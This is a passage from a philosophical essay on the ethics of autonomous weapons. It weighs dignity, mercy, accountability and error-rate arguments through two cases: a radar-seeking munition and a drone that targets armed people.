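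The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) makes a human rights case for a ban in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He writes that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn, 2022). Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms reduce people to data points and that a machine cannot understand the value of a life because it is not alive.

A defender of advance approval can reply to Heyns that the commander did deliberate, perhaps for a whole morning. Asaro, as quoted by Devitt, says a lethal decision is legitimate only if the human has enough time to deliberate, is well trained and informed, and can be held accountable. A careful commander may meet all of these requirements before launch. But Asaro applies them to the person who verifies the targets and starts the attack on them. The commander in Case B verified only a description, and cannot have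 deliberated about a man who had not yet arrived.

Simpson and Müller argue that what counts as an insult depends partly on convention, and they think the sense of disrespect will fade as robots become part of ordinary life, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. They may be right about that, but people can get used to things that are wrong. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the targets, because authorisation and routine weaken moral restraint. If that is right, getting used to these weapons would make the problem worse.

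### Artillery and unseen soldiers

A stronger reply is that armies have long killed soldiers without anyone judging them individually. A gunner who shells a trench several kilometres away does not know who is in it, or whether one of them was about to desert. Few people think this violates the dead soldiers' dignity. Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to that argument, calls the supposed difference from accepted weapons illusory.

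The rules of war let an army attack enemy combatants because of their role, without requiring a judgement about each soldier's conduct. Police officers, by contrast, may normally shoot only a person who poses a threat at that moment, so individual judgement matters much more in policing. Heyns was discussing law enforcement when he called the use of force by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity", as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes.

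However, the artillery officer has usually decided to attack a particular group, such as the soldiers in that trench this morning. The commander in Case B has approved attacks on whoever appears with a rifle in the next half hour. The artillery equivalent would be shelling a crossroads in case someone was passing. Many people would object to that, but mainly because of the danger to civilians. If only enemy soldiers could be there, it is hard to see why their deaths would be more degrading than those in the trench.

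The comparison therefore shows that it is not always wrong to kill a soldier whose individual case nobody has considered. It does not excuse killing fighters who are surrendering or badly wounded, because attackers have a duty to each of those people to spare them. Gunners often cannot see such fighters, but they can stop firing when an observer reports a surrender. The drone in Case B, as it stands, could film a wounded man and then kill him because he is still holding a rifle.

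The improved drone would spare him. The dignity objection would then rest only on the conviction that a human should choose each person who dies. Casualty figures cannot refute that conviction, but the people who hold it need to explain why it matters so much to the victim whether a human chose him individually or only chose a description that he fits.

### Sending a weapon and sending soldiers

Commanders also approve killing in advance when they send soldiers. A captain who orders a patrol to ambush fighters on a road does not know whom the patrol will meet, but the soldiers can use their own judgement when they get there.

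Suppose the commander in Case A sends six soldiers to blow up a radar. They could refuse if they thought the order was unlawful, or wait for the van to drive away. If they found the enemy packing up to leave, they might realise that the attack no longer had a purpose. They might let a frightened conscript run, although the law would allow them to shoot him. The munition can do none of these things, so the commander has to foresee such situations or accept that nobody will respond to them.

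Soldiers can also depart from their orders for the worse, as when they panic, take revenge or shoot prisoners. A munition that only compares radar pulses does not act from fear or anger, but it will carry out an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one. Simpson and Müller note that autonomous weapons could also undermine efforts to encourage soldiers to refuse to fight in unjust wars.

Mercy is difficult to weigh because an enemy fighter has no right to it. If the patrol could lawfully have shot him, he cannot complain that the munition killed him. Still, some people survive wars because a soldier chose not to fire, and fewer would if commanders sent machines instead.

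An example in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) complicates the case for human judgement on the ground. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and they were 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

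Ramos accepts that AI might have helped that day by pointing out contradictions in the reports. But he argues that a machine should never make the decision in close ground combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge". A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less ambiguity.

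His own mistake shows that human judgement can fail even with good soldiers and plenty of information. It also shows a person on the spot accepting responsibility at once, which a munition cannot do. His claim about AI is less secure. Even if a machine only computes, it might mistake fewer children for bombers than a tired platoon leader does. We would need tests to find out, and the results may change as the machines improve. For now, Case B resembles the street that worries him. Case A lies between that street and the open ocean, because the sector has few people but they are hard to keep track of.

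### If the machine is more accurate

If well-trained soldiers still shoot the wrong people, it might be wrong *not* to use a machine that makes fewer mistakes. According to Simpson and Müller, the roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that these weapons are justified if they lead to fewer deaths than human soldiers would. In a later article, *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow also sees some ethical case for letting machines choose targets in certain settings.

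Suppose soldiers kill a civilian by mistake in 3% of engagements and a machine does so in 1%. Over 100 engagements, an army that sends soldiers instead of the machine can expect two more civilian deaths. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the families by saying that a human had to make the decision. Anyone who agrees with Heyns that machine killing is wrong in principle has to accept these extra deaths, which becomes very hard if the machine is accurate enough.

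But a lower error rate does not always mean fewer deaths. If the machine is cheap and puts no soldiers at risk, commanders may use it more often than they would send soldiers. If they used it in 500 engagements, the expected number of civilians killed would be five, compared with three if they had sent soldiers 100 times. The extra strikes might be worth it, but the army would have to justify them separately.

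If software flags doubtful targets and a person makes the decision, as Ramos proposes, they might make fewer mistakes together than either would alone. In that case, the argument from accuracy favours keeping the human. But this arrangement needs a working communications link, so jamming rules it out for the munition in Case A. The commander in Case B has alternatives that jamming would not affect.

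The error rates also have to be realistic. *Crimes of Dispassion* criticises much of the writing in favour of autonomous weapons for relying on an abstract and overly idealised view of them. In Case A, good trials can provide a realistic rate. If the alternative is a heavier air raid that would endanger more civilians, the commander has a strong moral reason to choose the munition. There is no comparable reason to use the drone in Case B, because its main fault is the target profile, not the software's accuracy.

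### Aiming at radars and aiming at people

Worries about blame, failure rates and tracking apply to any weapon that might kill someone. The dignity objection and the concern about surrendering or wounded fighters apply mainly to weapons aimed at people. But the munition in Case A will probably kill the radar's crew, whom nobody has judged individually either. Critics who would ban only weapons aimed at people need a reason to treat the crew's deaths differently.

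Part of the reason is that the commander has judged that destroying an enemy radar is worth the deaths of its crew, a judgement that would also hold if a pilot had dropped the bomb. The commander in Case B cannot rely on such a judgement for an armed civilian, whose death does nothing for the mission.

The crew can also reduce the danger to themselves. They are at risk because they operate a radar for the enemy, and they can switch it off or walk away from the truck. If they surrendered but left the radar transmitting, they would still have to move away from it. A farmer in Case B who carries a rifle to guard his sheep does not know that the rifle has made him a target, so he has no reason to put it down.
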